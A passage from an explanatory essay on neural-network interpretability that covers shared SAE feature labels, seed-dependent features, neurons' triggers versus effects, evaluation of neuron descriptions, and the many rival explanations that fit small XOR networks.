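McCann also suggests a correction that takes less computation: dividing the detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.009. Anyone could avoid this penalty by adding a meaningless serial number to each label. The number wouldn't raise the discrimination score, though, because it wouldn't help the model choose between the texts.

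McCann did not run the discrimination score on model-written labels or count how many of those labels are shared, but expects the problem to be worse for them. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide related evidence in *SAEExplainer*, which compares labels for 2,000 features of Llama 3.1 8B. They took the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar directions and counted how many had labels among the 10% most similar in meaning. The share was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 3.7% for labels by a model they had trained for the task. If wording and direction were unrelated, we would expect 10%. One feature's default label was "Technical terms related to databases and software development", while the trained model described it as code that fills and migrates databases. At least some of the overlap comes from vague labels, and a better explainer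 can reduce it.

### When sharing a label is harmless

The collection is not a random sample of features, because Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, were looking for the features that most affect how a model chooses between singular and plural verbs. They used four kinds of sentence, including ones like "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" rather than "has". Features that affect this choice will often respond to plural nouns. A random sample of 722 features would probably share fewer labels, so we shouldn't apply the figure of seven candidates to a whole SAE. However, a whole SAE may have more than 100,000 features, which would increase sharing because the number of three-word labels is limited.

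A shared label can also be true of every feature that has it, just as "a brown dog" can accurately describe many dogs. Features already have index numbers to identify them, so a label may only need to describe the kind of thing a feature responds to.

Whether that is enough depends on how people use the label. In another experiment, Marks and colleagues took a classifier that was meant to recognise people's professions but had learned to rely on gender, and removed the features that a person judged irrelevant to profession. Its accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its accuracy on gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Ten features in the collection have the label "she", and someone removing information about gender doesn't need to tell them apart. But someone who wants to change how a model handles plurals only in algebra would need to distinguish between the features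 labelled "plural nouns".

"Plural nouns" and "plural nouns in algebra" are input-separable explanations of any one feature, so we can decide between them by testing the feature on more varied text. But if "plural nouns" correctly describes two features, further testing won't find an error in the label for either one.

### Features that change with the SAE

McCann's counts take the features themselves as given, but an SAE's features depend partly on how researchers train it.

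Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features one to one across the two SAEs to make the paired directions as similar as possible overall. They called a feature shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees or less). Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were shared for larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

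A feature can have a good explanation and still not reappear in another SAE. Features shared by more SAEs had higher detection scores on average, but some unshared features also scored well. One unshared feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87. The feature paired with it in the other SAE pointed in a very different direction and had a vague explanation that scored 0.56.

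The 96 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 agreed more closely. On average, a feature had a match in another SAE about 75% of the time, and only about 10% of features almost never had one. These SAEs were half the size of the Pythia ones, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller SAEs overlap more. Removing unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

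Although the unstable features differed from one SAE to another, together they covered much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each SAE divides this region differently. They tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every SAE, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produces all of them in real models.

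Size matters as well as the random start. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six features, one for each colour and shape. A larger one could learn nine, one for each combination. Suppose the network represents a blue square by adding a vector for "blue" to a vector for "square":

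$$x = d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}} = d_{\text{blue square}}$$

Both SAEs reconstruct $x$ perfectly, but the larger one needs one active feature instead of two. Training rewards fewer active features, so it favours a single "blue square" feature even if the network treats colour and shape separately.

Leask and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They trained another SAE on the feature directions of a large one, and it split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. The decomposition was approximate, accounting for about 55% of the variance in the directions. Smaller SAEs were incomplete, since their reconstructions usually improved when the researchers added features from a larger SAE that had no close counterpart in the smaller one. They concluded that no single size gives a unique and complete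 list of features that cannot be divided further, and they were unsure whether such a list exists.

How much two SAEs agree also depends on what we compare. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can have identical directions but never be active together, and that features that are always active together can have directions at right angles. The 42% and 30% figures come from comparing directions, and comparing activations or effects could give different figures.

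### An exception for the word "state"

Even within one SAE, the boundary between two features can be arbitrary. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for comparing features side by side and gave it to three experts, along with 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. One expert found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state". Another feature was active on "state". Each label looked accurate on its own, and the expert noticed the odd division only when reading the two together.

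The pressure towards fewer active features can also produce such a gap. If a feature for "state" also carries the information that the word begins with "sta", the more general feature can stay inactive, and the SAE uses one fewer active feature. The correct explanation of the general feature is then "words beginning with 'sta', except 'state'", and a test on "state" would confirm it. But the exception may be a product of the SAE, in which case it isn't evidence of how the language model handles spelling.

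Kim and colleagues call this incoherent splitting, and it seems to be rare. The counts from the three experts' sessions were 57, 18 and 42 such features, at most 0.35% of the total. These counts are rough, because each expert labelled only around a hundred features fully by hand and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. The classifier's labels often disagreed with a reference set that one researcher had prepared with help from a language model.

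### What "the model uses its plural-noun feature" claims

Earlier cases had one neuron and several explanations of it. Here one explanation fits several features, and the list of features may change when someone trains another SAE. Two researchers who disagree about a neuron are at least discussing the same object, because the model's weights fix what it is. Two researchers with different SAEs may give different accounts of the same model and both be right about their own features. (A whole network can also have several explanations that pass every test, even without an SAE.)

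This weakens claims such as "the model uses its plural-noun feature to choose the verb", which McCann recommends reading as claims about one of the features with that label. If switching off one such feature leaves the verbs unchanged, the model may still rely on information about plurals that other features carry. If the verbs change, that feature had an effect, but we don't yet know whether an SAE trained from a different random start would contain it. Someone who monitors a model through the "sta" feature would also miss every mention of "state".

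To make a more careful claim, a researcher would name the SAE and the feature's index number, report what happens when they switch off all the features with the same label, and say whether the result holds for SAEs with other starting weights. For a claim about a neuron, the researcher should also switch off all the neurons with the same label, because a model can have many neurons that respond to plural nouns, and a label that fits all of them doesn't show which ones affect the verb.

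## The "John" and "Colorado" neurons: what triggers a neuron and what it does

A label such as "plural nouns" usually describes the texts that activate a neuron, and it may leave out what the neuron does once it is active. Shone and Dunlap give the example of neuron 2760 in layer 28 (L28 n2760) of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This neuron adds "John" to the model's output when a prompt asks about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automated description that Choi and colleagues published for this neuron doesn't mention John.

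The neuron looks polysemantic from these inputs, because password cracking and the New Testament have little in common, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. The description probably left this effect out because Choi's team chose between candidates by simulation score, which measures only how well a description predicts when the neuron is active. "Adds the name John" would have scored well only if the simulator could predict where "John" was about to appear.

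People who use these descriptions should therefore be careful about what they infer from them. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) uses them to sort the neurons active when the model reads moral questions, but does not treat a description as evidence that a neuron performs moral reasoning.

### How the neuron writes "John"

In Llama models, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms:

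$$a = \operatorname{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x), \qquad \operatorname{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The first term works as a gate. It is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $z$ is large and negative. The other term can have either sign. The neuron then adds $a \cdot w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is its output vector.

Suppose the gate's input is 4 and the other term is −3. The gate's value is then 3.93, the activation is −11.8, and the neuron adds −11.8$w$. If the gate's input were −4 instead, the gate would be almost closed and the activation would be only +0.22. Likewise, the gate of L28 n2760 is open only when the neuron's activation is negative. The vector that adds "John" is therefore −$w$, and someone who looked up the words that $w$ promotes would conclude the opposite of what the neuron does.

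Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change what it writes. A neuron always adds the same vector, and the text determines only how much of it and with which sign. So L28 n2760 can't add "John" after one prompt and "Denver" after another, unless its sign flips and "Denver" happens to lie in the opposite direction.

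To find out what a vector promotes, researchers have to translate it into words. The simplest method is the logit lens, which Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains. The lens sends a vector from a middle layer straight to the model's final step, which gives each token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. This ignores whatever the remaining layers would have done with the vector.

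Shone and Dunlap used a newer method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Averaging Jacobians over many positions in many texts gives one vector $g_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. We can then estimate how strongly a neuron promotes that token:

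$$s_v = a\,(g_v \cdot w)$$

For L28 n2760, $a$ is negative, so the tokens it promotes are the ones for which $g_v \cdot w$ is also negative.

These readings are estimates. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some text positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. They built a revised lens that groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and gives little weight to the groups with poor readings. A lens also describes an average effect over many texts, which may differ from the effect on any particular text. Shone and Dunlap therefore checked their hypotheses by switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers. They found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

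They also found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases. This is consistent with the older observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because many different situations can require the same output. But it weakens one argument for abandoning neurons, which is that each one is a mixture of unrelated things. The figure depends on someone's judgment of which concepts are unrelated, and on a lens that can only identify concepts that have tokens in the vocabulary.

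Switching off L28 n2760 might not stop the model from answering "John". Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Arora and colleagues studied how the same model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons encoded the step from the city to its state, and steering them changed the answer. A test of a single neuron should therefore measure the probability of "John", which can fall noticeably even if the answer stays the same.

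### The "Colorado" neuron and its modes

Two weeks before Shone and Dunlap's posts, researchers at Goodfire published another way to describe what neurons do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them.

For each neuron they studied, the team traced which earlier neurons drove its activation in a given text and which later neurons used its output. They called the result a subcircuit. They then grouped similar subcircuits into modes, each of which is one way the model uses the neuron. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The rest had a few modes, and the team accepts that some neurons really are polysemantic.

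One neuron has a main mode for "Colorado" and a rare one for "Tornado". Several explanations could cover both:

- The neuron responds to Colorado and, separately, to tornadoes.
- It responds to a part of the United States and its weather.
- It responds to words that end in "ado".

These explanations are input-separable. "Avocado" and "desperado" should activate the neuron if the spelling explanation is right, and a text about blizzards in Denver that never names the state should activate it if the region explanation is right. If the same earlier spelling neurons drive it in both modes, that also favours the spelling explanation. If neurons for American places drive it in one mode and neurons for storms in the other, it looks more like a neuron with two functions.

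The model can use the neuron differently in the two modes even though its output vector is the same. Later neurons read the whole residual stream, which also contains other neurons' outputs. A later neuron that requires both this vector and a signal for bad weather would activate on the tornado texts but not on the others.

This shows why counts of a neuron's "jobs" vary between methods. L28 n2760 has one job if we count by what it adds to the output, but it might well have two if we count by what triggers it, since the neurons that drive it in a question about software may differ from those that drive it in a question about the Bible. Both counts are valid, so a claim that most neurons do one thing is incomplete until we know which count is meant.

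### Four tests of a description

Language model agents wrote Goodfire's descriptions after running their own experiments on each neuron. The team evaluated the descriptions in four ways.

In the detection test, a judge model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when passages that activated the neuron were mixed with random text. This comparison is fairly easy, because random text rarely resembles the passages that activate a neuron. The description could also omit one of the neuron's modes and still score 95%, if half the passages were active, the omitted mode accounted for 10% of the active ones, and the judge never gave a false alarm.

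**Mode classification** tests whether one can use the description to tell which of the neuron's modes a passage belongs to. It can catch a description that correctly predicts when the neuron fires but doesn't distinguish between two of the neuron's uses.

**Simulation.** The judge predicted the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers ran the model with the predicted values in place of the real ones. They compared the result with the damage from removing the neuron. We can write the measure as

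$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{best}}}$$

where $L$ is the model's loss and $L_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest loss that any restoration could reach. The descriptions recovered 73% where activations were strong. If at most 10 units of damage could be undone, the simulated activations undid 7.3.

In input synthesis, a model used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the description identifies something the neuron responds to, but it doesn't show that the description is complete. A model given only the description "Colorado" might write such a text for a neuron that also responds to tornadoes.

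The simulation test can't distinguish between descriptions that differ only about the neuron's effect. It runs the altered model and measures the loss, but like OpenAI's ablation score, it only replaces the neuron's activations with predicted ones.

### How many neurons have one job?

Cammarata, who worked on OpenAI's 2023 study and is now at Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. Cammarata reports that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% were not yet understood. The 2023 study found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but the models and standards differ too much for a direct comparison.

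Cammarata attributes most of the remaining untidiness to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its response from one thing to something closely related, and then to something related to that. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think they had nothing in common.

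Another of Cammarata's examples is a neuron for the *Titanic*. An automated tool reported that it had several unrelated functions, but inspection showed that it often detected that "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. As with "John", inputs that seemed unrelated had a common continuation.

The essay gives 90% as a rough figure. It depends on how weak an activation has to be before we ignore it, and on what we count as one thing. The *Titanic* neuron's weak activations include stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Someone who counts these separately will find more jobs than someone who calls them all offshoots.

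Two published objections concern the evidence. testingthewaters asks for tests on more varied text and suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. inneratom-ai examines the claim that models need only a few of their neurons at a time. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, about 7.8%, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. However, they left untouched an additional expert that processes every token. If that expert's neurons are counted, the share kept is about 18%.

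Using the same 2.9% limit, inneratom-ai found a twentyfold rise across the Gemma 3 models, from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. A larger model may therefore have more to explain on each token, even if every neuron is easy to describe. The study also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. It is unknown whether this is true of the model Goodfire used, and inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

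*DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into more specific subunits, provides a counterexample. One neuron's description had a high score of 0.93, yet the neuron responded to two quite different kinds of input, mathematical notation and everyday prose. The neuron is from a Gemma model with only 270 million parameters, and neurons in a model that small may be more mixed than those in a larger one.

Other evidence favours neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, networks that learn to reproduce what an MLP layer does with only a few features active at a time. Many of these features matched single neurons in both direction and activity, and the strongest neuron activations were about as easy to interpret as the transcoders'. The features that didn't match neurons varied with the random initialisation, although many of them also represented interpretable concepts.

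There is good evidence that the inputs that strongly activate a neuron often have a short description. The share of neurons with a single function is much less certain, and none of these studies justifies inferring a neuron's effect from the inputs that activate it.

### Rivals or answers to different questions

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it made the model write about war. The feature promotes the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", so the labels "business competition" and "war" explain it together.

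The team tried two ways of writing descriptions from outputs. For VocabProj, they projected a feature's vector onto the vocabulary, much as the logit lens does, and gave an explainer the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses most. For TokenChange, the only one of the two that intervenes on the model, they amplified the feature while the model read 32 random passages and recorded which tokens' logits changed most.

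They then ran two tests on these descriptions and on ordinary ones based on activating text. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five produced higher activations on average. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature and two random features, and a judge had to pick which of the three resulting texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

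For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Choi and colleagues' descriptions passed the input test 89.8% of the time, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. The order was generally reversed in the output test, with gaps as large as 15 to 30 percentage points in some settings. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best overall. The output test is noisy, and even good descriptions passed it only 45 to 50% of the time for MLP layers, perhaps because a single MLP unit changes the text too little for a judge to notice.

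Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 SAE features by hand. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they covered different but complementary aspects, as with "war", and for another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input description. For the remaining 13% the descriptions had no clear relation.

A description of what triggers a neuron and a description of what it does can both be true. For example, the same neuron can be active on business competition and make "war" more likely. Liu and Deng (2026) draw the same distinction for SAE features in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* Each feature reads from the residual stream through one vector and writes to it through another. In Llama 3.1 8B, early features mostly had a clear connection to input tokens, and late features to output tokens.

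The two kinds of explanation conflict if each is taken to give the single thing that the neuron represents. The theories of content discussed with the frog would then disagree, because content depends on how the rest of the system uses a signal in Millikan's theory and on what the detector responds to in Neander's. For practical purposes we can often avoid the choice. Someone monitoring text for threats needs to know what activates a neuron, and someone steering a model needs to know what the neuron adds. Shone and Dunlap used both kinds of evidence to select neurons for safety work. The chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

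Evidence about a neuron's effect can also suggest a better description of its trigger. Because L28 n2760 adds "John", we might guess that it is active wherever "John" is a likely answer. We could check by asking the model for the first name of the Beatle who wrote "Imagine". If the neuron were active there too, "before the name John" would describe its inputs better than any list of topics. These descriptions are input-separable, so we can choose between them by testing inputs, even though the idea came from the output.

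Gur-Arieh's team used a similar approach on SAE features that had never been active in any recorded text. They built prompts from descriptions of the features' outputs and from the tokens the features promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream but only 9.1% of those in MLP layers. Most of the successes came from prompts of two tokens, a start marker and a token the feature promoted or suppressed, so they are better evidence of a link between inputs and outputs than of the accuracy of the written descriptions.

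### Why activations don't determine effects

The full-stop neuron might signal a capital letter or count sentences, and these two explanations agree on every activation but disagree about the neuron's effects. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general result of this kind, about whether data on a model's activations and outputs, collected without intervening, can determine what an intervention would do.

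Their simplest example has two units that always have the same activation, so every observation has the form $(x, x)$. Suppose the output also always equals $x$. The model might compute the output from the first unit or from the second. If we raise the first unit by 1 and leave the other alone, the output rises by 1 in the first case and stays the same in the second. We couldn't have predicted which would happen from any amount of ordinary data, because the two units never differed.

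The general proof follows the same idea. Let $F(h)$ be the model's output when its activations are $h$, and let $\zeta$ be a direction at right angles to every difference between observed activations. We can define another possible response,

$$F_\zeta(h) = F(h) + \zeta \cdot (h - h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is one of the observed activations. The added term is zero for everything observed, so $F$ and $F_\zeta$ fit the data equally well. But if an intervention changes the activations by $\Delta$, its predicted effect differs between them by $\zeta \cdot \Delta$. If $\Delta$ lies even partly outside the directions in which the observed activations varied, we can choose $\zeta$ to make that difference any size and either sign. A correlation, or any other statistic computed from the observations, is then compatible with every possible effect.

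In the experiments, each group had at most 11 comparable prompts, so its activations varied along at most ten directions. Nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside those directions. More text would cover more directions and might narrow the gap, but only along directions that natural text produces.

A researcher with the model's weights can simply calculate what the data leave open. The gradient $\nabla F$ gives the rate at which the output changes with each activation. For a neuron at one position in the text, the predicted effect of switching it off is

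$$\Delta F \approx -a\,(w \cdot \nabla F)$$

Guo and colleagues compared gradients with linear probes, which fit a straight line to the observed activations and outputs. They switched off single SAE features in four models and checked whether the probability of the right answer rose or fell as predicted. Among features that had an effect, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases and probes in 17–35%.

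The probes did worse than a coin toss partly because they read only the last token of the prompt. They predicted no effect for features that were active only on earlier tokens, and the researchers counted each of these predictions as a miss. A better probe would have narrowed the gap, but it would still have estimated effects from correlations, while the gradient is calculated from the model itself.

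A feature whose activations track the right answer may have little effect on the model's output. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The researchers ranked features by how closely their activations tracked the right answers. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, but switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

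Gradients have limits too, because they describe the effect of a small change. When the researchers steered with five times a feature's highest recorded activation, the gradient's estimate was off by more than half its own size for 65–74% of the features they had selected by correlation. Finding the effect of a change that large requires making the change and measuring the result.

Guo's team studied SAE features, but their proof applies to any set of activations, including those of neurons. It shows that activation data can leave the effect of a feature or neuron underdetermined. The effect is still not indeterminate, because the model's weights fix it.

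### Which rivals an intervention can settle

Interventions work best when each explanation predicts a different, measurable change, as with the full-stop neuron and capital letters. Suppose one person thinks L28 n2760 adds the English word "John" and another thinks it adds the idea of a man with that name. We could test this by raising the neuron's effect in a French text about the Gospels. If "Jean" became more likely, that would support the second explanation, and if only "John" did, that would support the first.

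Liu and Deng point out that a feature can influence which earlier tokens the next attention layer attends to without promoting any particular word. If two explanations differ only about this influence, a list of promoted tokens won't separate them, but the attention pattern might. Where a feature's vector aligned with a clear group of tokens, they could confirm its effect directly. In 88–100% of pairs, switching off such a feature changed the score of its top token more than switching off a comparable feature without such a group.

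A failure to find an effect is harder to interpret. If we switch off a neuron and the probability of "John" hardly changes, the neuron may not contribute to "John", or other neurons may have compensated for its loss. We can test whole groups of neurons, as the 2023 studies of GPT-2 XL did, but the result applies to the group as a whole. Two explanations that assign the same role to different neurons in the group may fit that result equally well until someone tests those neurons in different combinations.

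The size of the change also matters. An activation five times higher than any that text produces may push the model into a state it never normally reaches. People could then agree on the result but disagree about whether it shows what the neuron normally does. It helps to keep the activation within the range that text produces, and to state in the explanation which range it covers.

Even a perfect intervention can leave some descriptions of an effect equally well supported. Suppose the model is choosing between three names, with logits of 2 for "John", 3 for "Luke" and 1 for "Mark". A neuron might promote "John" by adding 2 to its logit, or suppress "Luke" and "Mark" by subtracting 2 from each of theirs.

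| | John | Luke | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% |
| After adding 2 to "John" | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| After subtracting 2 from "Luke" and "Mark" | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |

The probabilities are the same because they depend only on the differences between logits. A researcher could read the logits to see which had changed, but the model's output would be the same either way. "Promotes John" and "suppresses the alternatives to John" therefore describe the same effect on the model's choice of name.

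## The XOR network: many explanations that pass every test

A computer can list nearly every possible explanation of a network with seven units, which nobody can do for a language model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks of about this size and searched for every explanation that met the standards researchers apply to larger models. They found more than 45,000 for one network. These explanations describe how the whole network produces its output, so they cover more than a label for one neuron does.

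### Two ways to find an explanation

XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. We can build it from simpler logic gates in several ways. One is "at least one input is 1, and not both". Another is "the first is 1 and the second isn't, or the second is 1 and the first isn't". A network that computes XOR correctly might be using either of these methods or a different one.

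An explanation in Méloux and colleagues' sense says which method the network uses and where. The method is a high-level algorithm, in this case an arrangement of logic gates. The place is a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that leads from the inputs to the output. A mapping connects the two by assigning gates to units and stating which activations count as 0 and which as 1. The mapping $\tau$ is consistent if

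$$\tau(f(h)) = g(\tau(h))$$

where $h$ is the activations coming into a unit, $f$ is what the unit computes from them and $g$ is the gate assigned to it. In other words, we get the same answer whether we run the network and then translate the result into 0s and 1s, or translate first and then apply the gate.

Researchers look for such explanations in two ways. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues took a network with two hidden layers of three units, ran every possible circuit as if it were a complete network, and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then looked for consistent gates for each unit and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

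The second way is to choose an algorithm and then look for it in the network, using an intervention as the test. We run the algorithm on one input, the source, and record the value of one gate. Then we run it on another input, the base, but replace that gate's value with the recorded one. We do the same in the network with the units mapped to the gate, and compare the outputs. The share of cases in which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy:

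$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{b,\,s} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{algorithm's output} = \text{network's output}\big]$$

Here $b$ is the base, $s$ is the source and $N$ is the number of possible inputs. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs to check. The researchers tried two algorithms on the same network, and both achieved a perfect score, with a combined 159 different mappings.

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the accepted criteria. By this definition, neither strategy produced an identifiable explanation.

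As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one, excluding networks for which the search found none. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because it had fewer units to spare for each gate, but the effect levelled off after four gates. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has at least that many unless its earlier layers contain none.

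### One unit, two gates

Some of these explanations differ only in how they code a unit's activations. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. Two of its first-layer units, P and Q, send their outputs to a second-layer unit, U. In the first twelve interpretations, P means "the inputs are not both 1" and Q means "neither input is 1". The meaning of U depends on whether the threshold for counting its activation as a 1 is 0.777 or 0.987.

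| Inputs | P | Q | Activation of U | U with cutoff 0.777 | U with cutoff 0.987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | between the cutoffs | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | above both | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | above both | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | below both | 0 | 0 |

With the lower cutoff, U is an OR gate, since it is 1 whenever P or Q is. With the higher cutoff, it computes "P but not Q", which is already XOR, so the output unit can just copy it. The two readings differ on where the network first computes XOR, although both are consistent with every activation.

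An intervention can separate these two explanations. Suppose we run the network on the inputs 0, 1 but replace U's activation with the one it has on 0, 0. With the lower cutoff, both activations count as 1, so the output should stay at 1. If the higher cutoff is right and the output unit copies U, the output should fall to 0. The explanations are therefore effect-separable, and both passed only because the circuit-first strategy never intervenes on a unit.

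U can be read in a third way, as a copy of P. This reading agrees with the OR reading in every row of the table, because the two differ only when P is 0 and Q is 1. No input produces that combination, since the inputs can't both be 1 and both be 0. But we could set P and Q to those values by hand and see what U does.

The other twelve interpretations are the first twelve with the roles of P and Q swapped. The swap is possible because each of these units has three levels of activation, one for each possible number of 1s in the input. Someone who could use three values instead of two would say that both units track how many inputs are 1 and have no reason to choose between the two sets of twelve.

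The number of distinct algorithm-first explanations for this network falls similarly. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four had perfect mappings, with twelve mappings in total. Swapping 0 and 1 in the intermediate values turns the first formula into the second and the third into the fourth, without changing which units are used. Counting mappings that differ only by this swap as one leaves six. (The circuit-first counts already exclude such swaps.) Some of the six differ only in which of two units holds the value of "at least one input is 1". If changing either unit alone has the predicted effect, both claims are true, and they conflict only if each is taken to identify the only place where the network stores that value.

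Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and use the same kind of simplification but propose different algorithms or different places in the network. Two explanations can meet this definition without contradicting each other, so finding many explanations is weak evidence of indeterminacy.

### A tie that interventions don't break

*Paper Spotlight*, a blog post about the study, gives a harder case, a network with three hidden units. $h_1$ copies the first input, $h_2$ copies the second, and $h_3$ is 1 if both inputs are 1. The output is 1 if $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$ is more than ½. Two imaginary students explain how the network computes XOR.

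Alice finds two signals in the hidden layer, $h_1 - h_3$ ("the first input but not the second") and $h_2 - h_3$ ("the second but not the first"). She concludes that the output unit is an OR gate. Bob finds $1 - h_3$ ("not both") and $h_1 + h_2 - h_3$ ("at least one"), and concludes that it is an AND gate. Both are regrouping the same sum:

$$(h_1 - h_3) + (h_2 - h_3) - \tfrac12 \;=\; (1 - h_3) + (h_1 + h_2 - h_3) - \tfrac32$$

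The output is 1 when this quantity is positive, so the students agree for any values of the hidden units, including values that no input produces. The table counts a signal as on if it is at least 1, and omits cases that differ from a listed one only by swapping $h_1$ and $h_2$.

| $h_1, h_2, h_3$ | Produced by | Alice's signals | Bob's signals | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | inputs 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
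| 1, 0, 0 | inputs 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | inputs 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | intervention only | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | intervention only | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | intervention only | −1, −1 | 0, −1 | 0 |

In every row, the output is 1 exactly when at least one of Alice's signals is on, and also exactly when both of Bob's are on. No intervention on the hidden units can show that one student is right and the other wrong. This comes closer than any earlier case involving an actual network to a pair of rival explanations that no test can separate.

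In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose treating two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By that test, Alice and Bob have described different algorithms rather than one algorithm in two ways. A network with only two hidden units, which compute Alice's two signals, implements her algorithm but can't be implementing Bob's. Both units are 0 on the inputs 0, 0 and also on 1, 1, so nothing in the hidden layer corresponds to Bob's "not both", which is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

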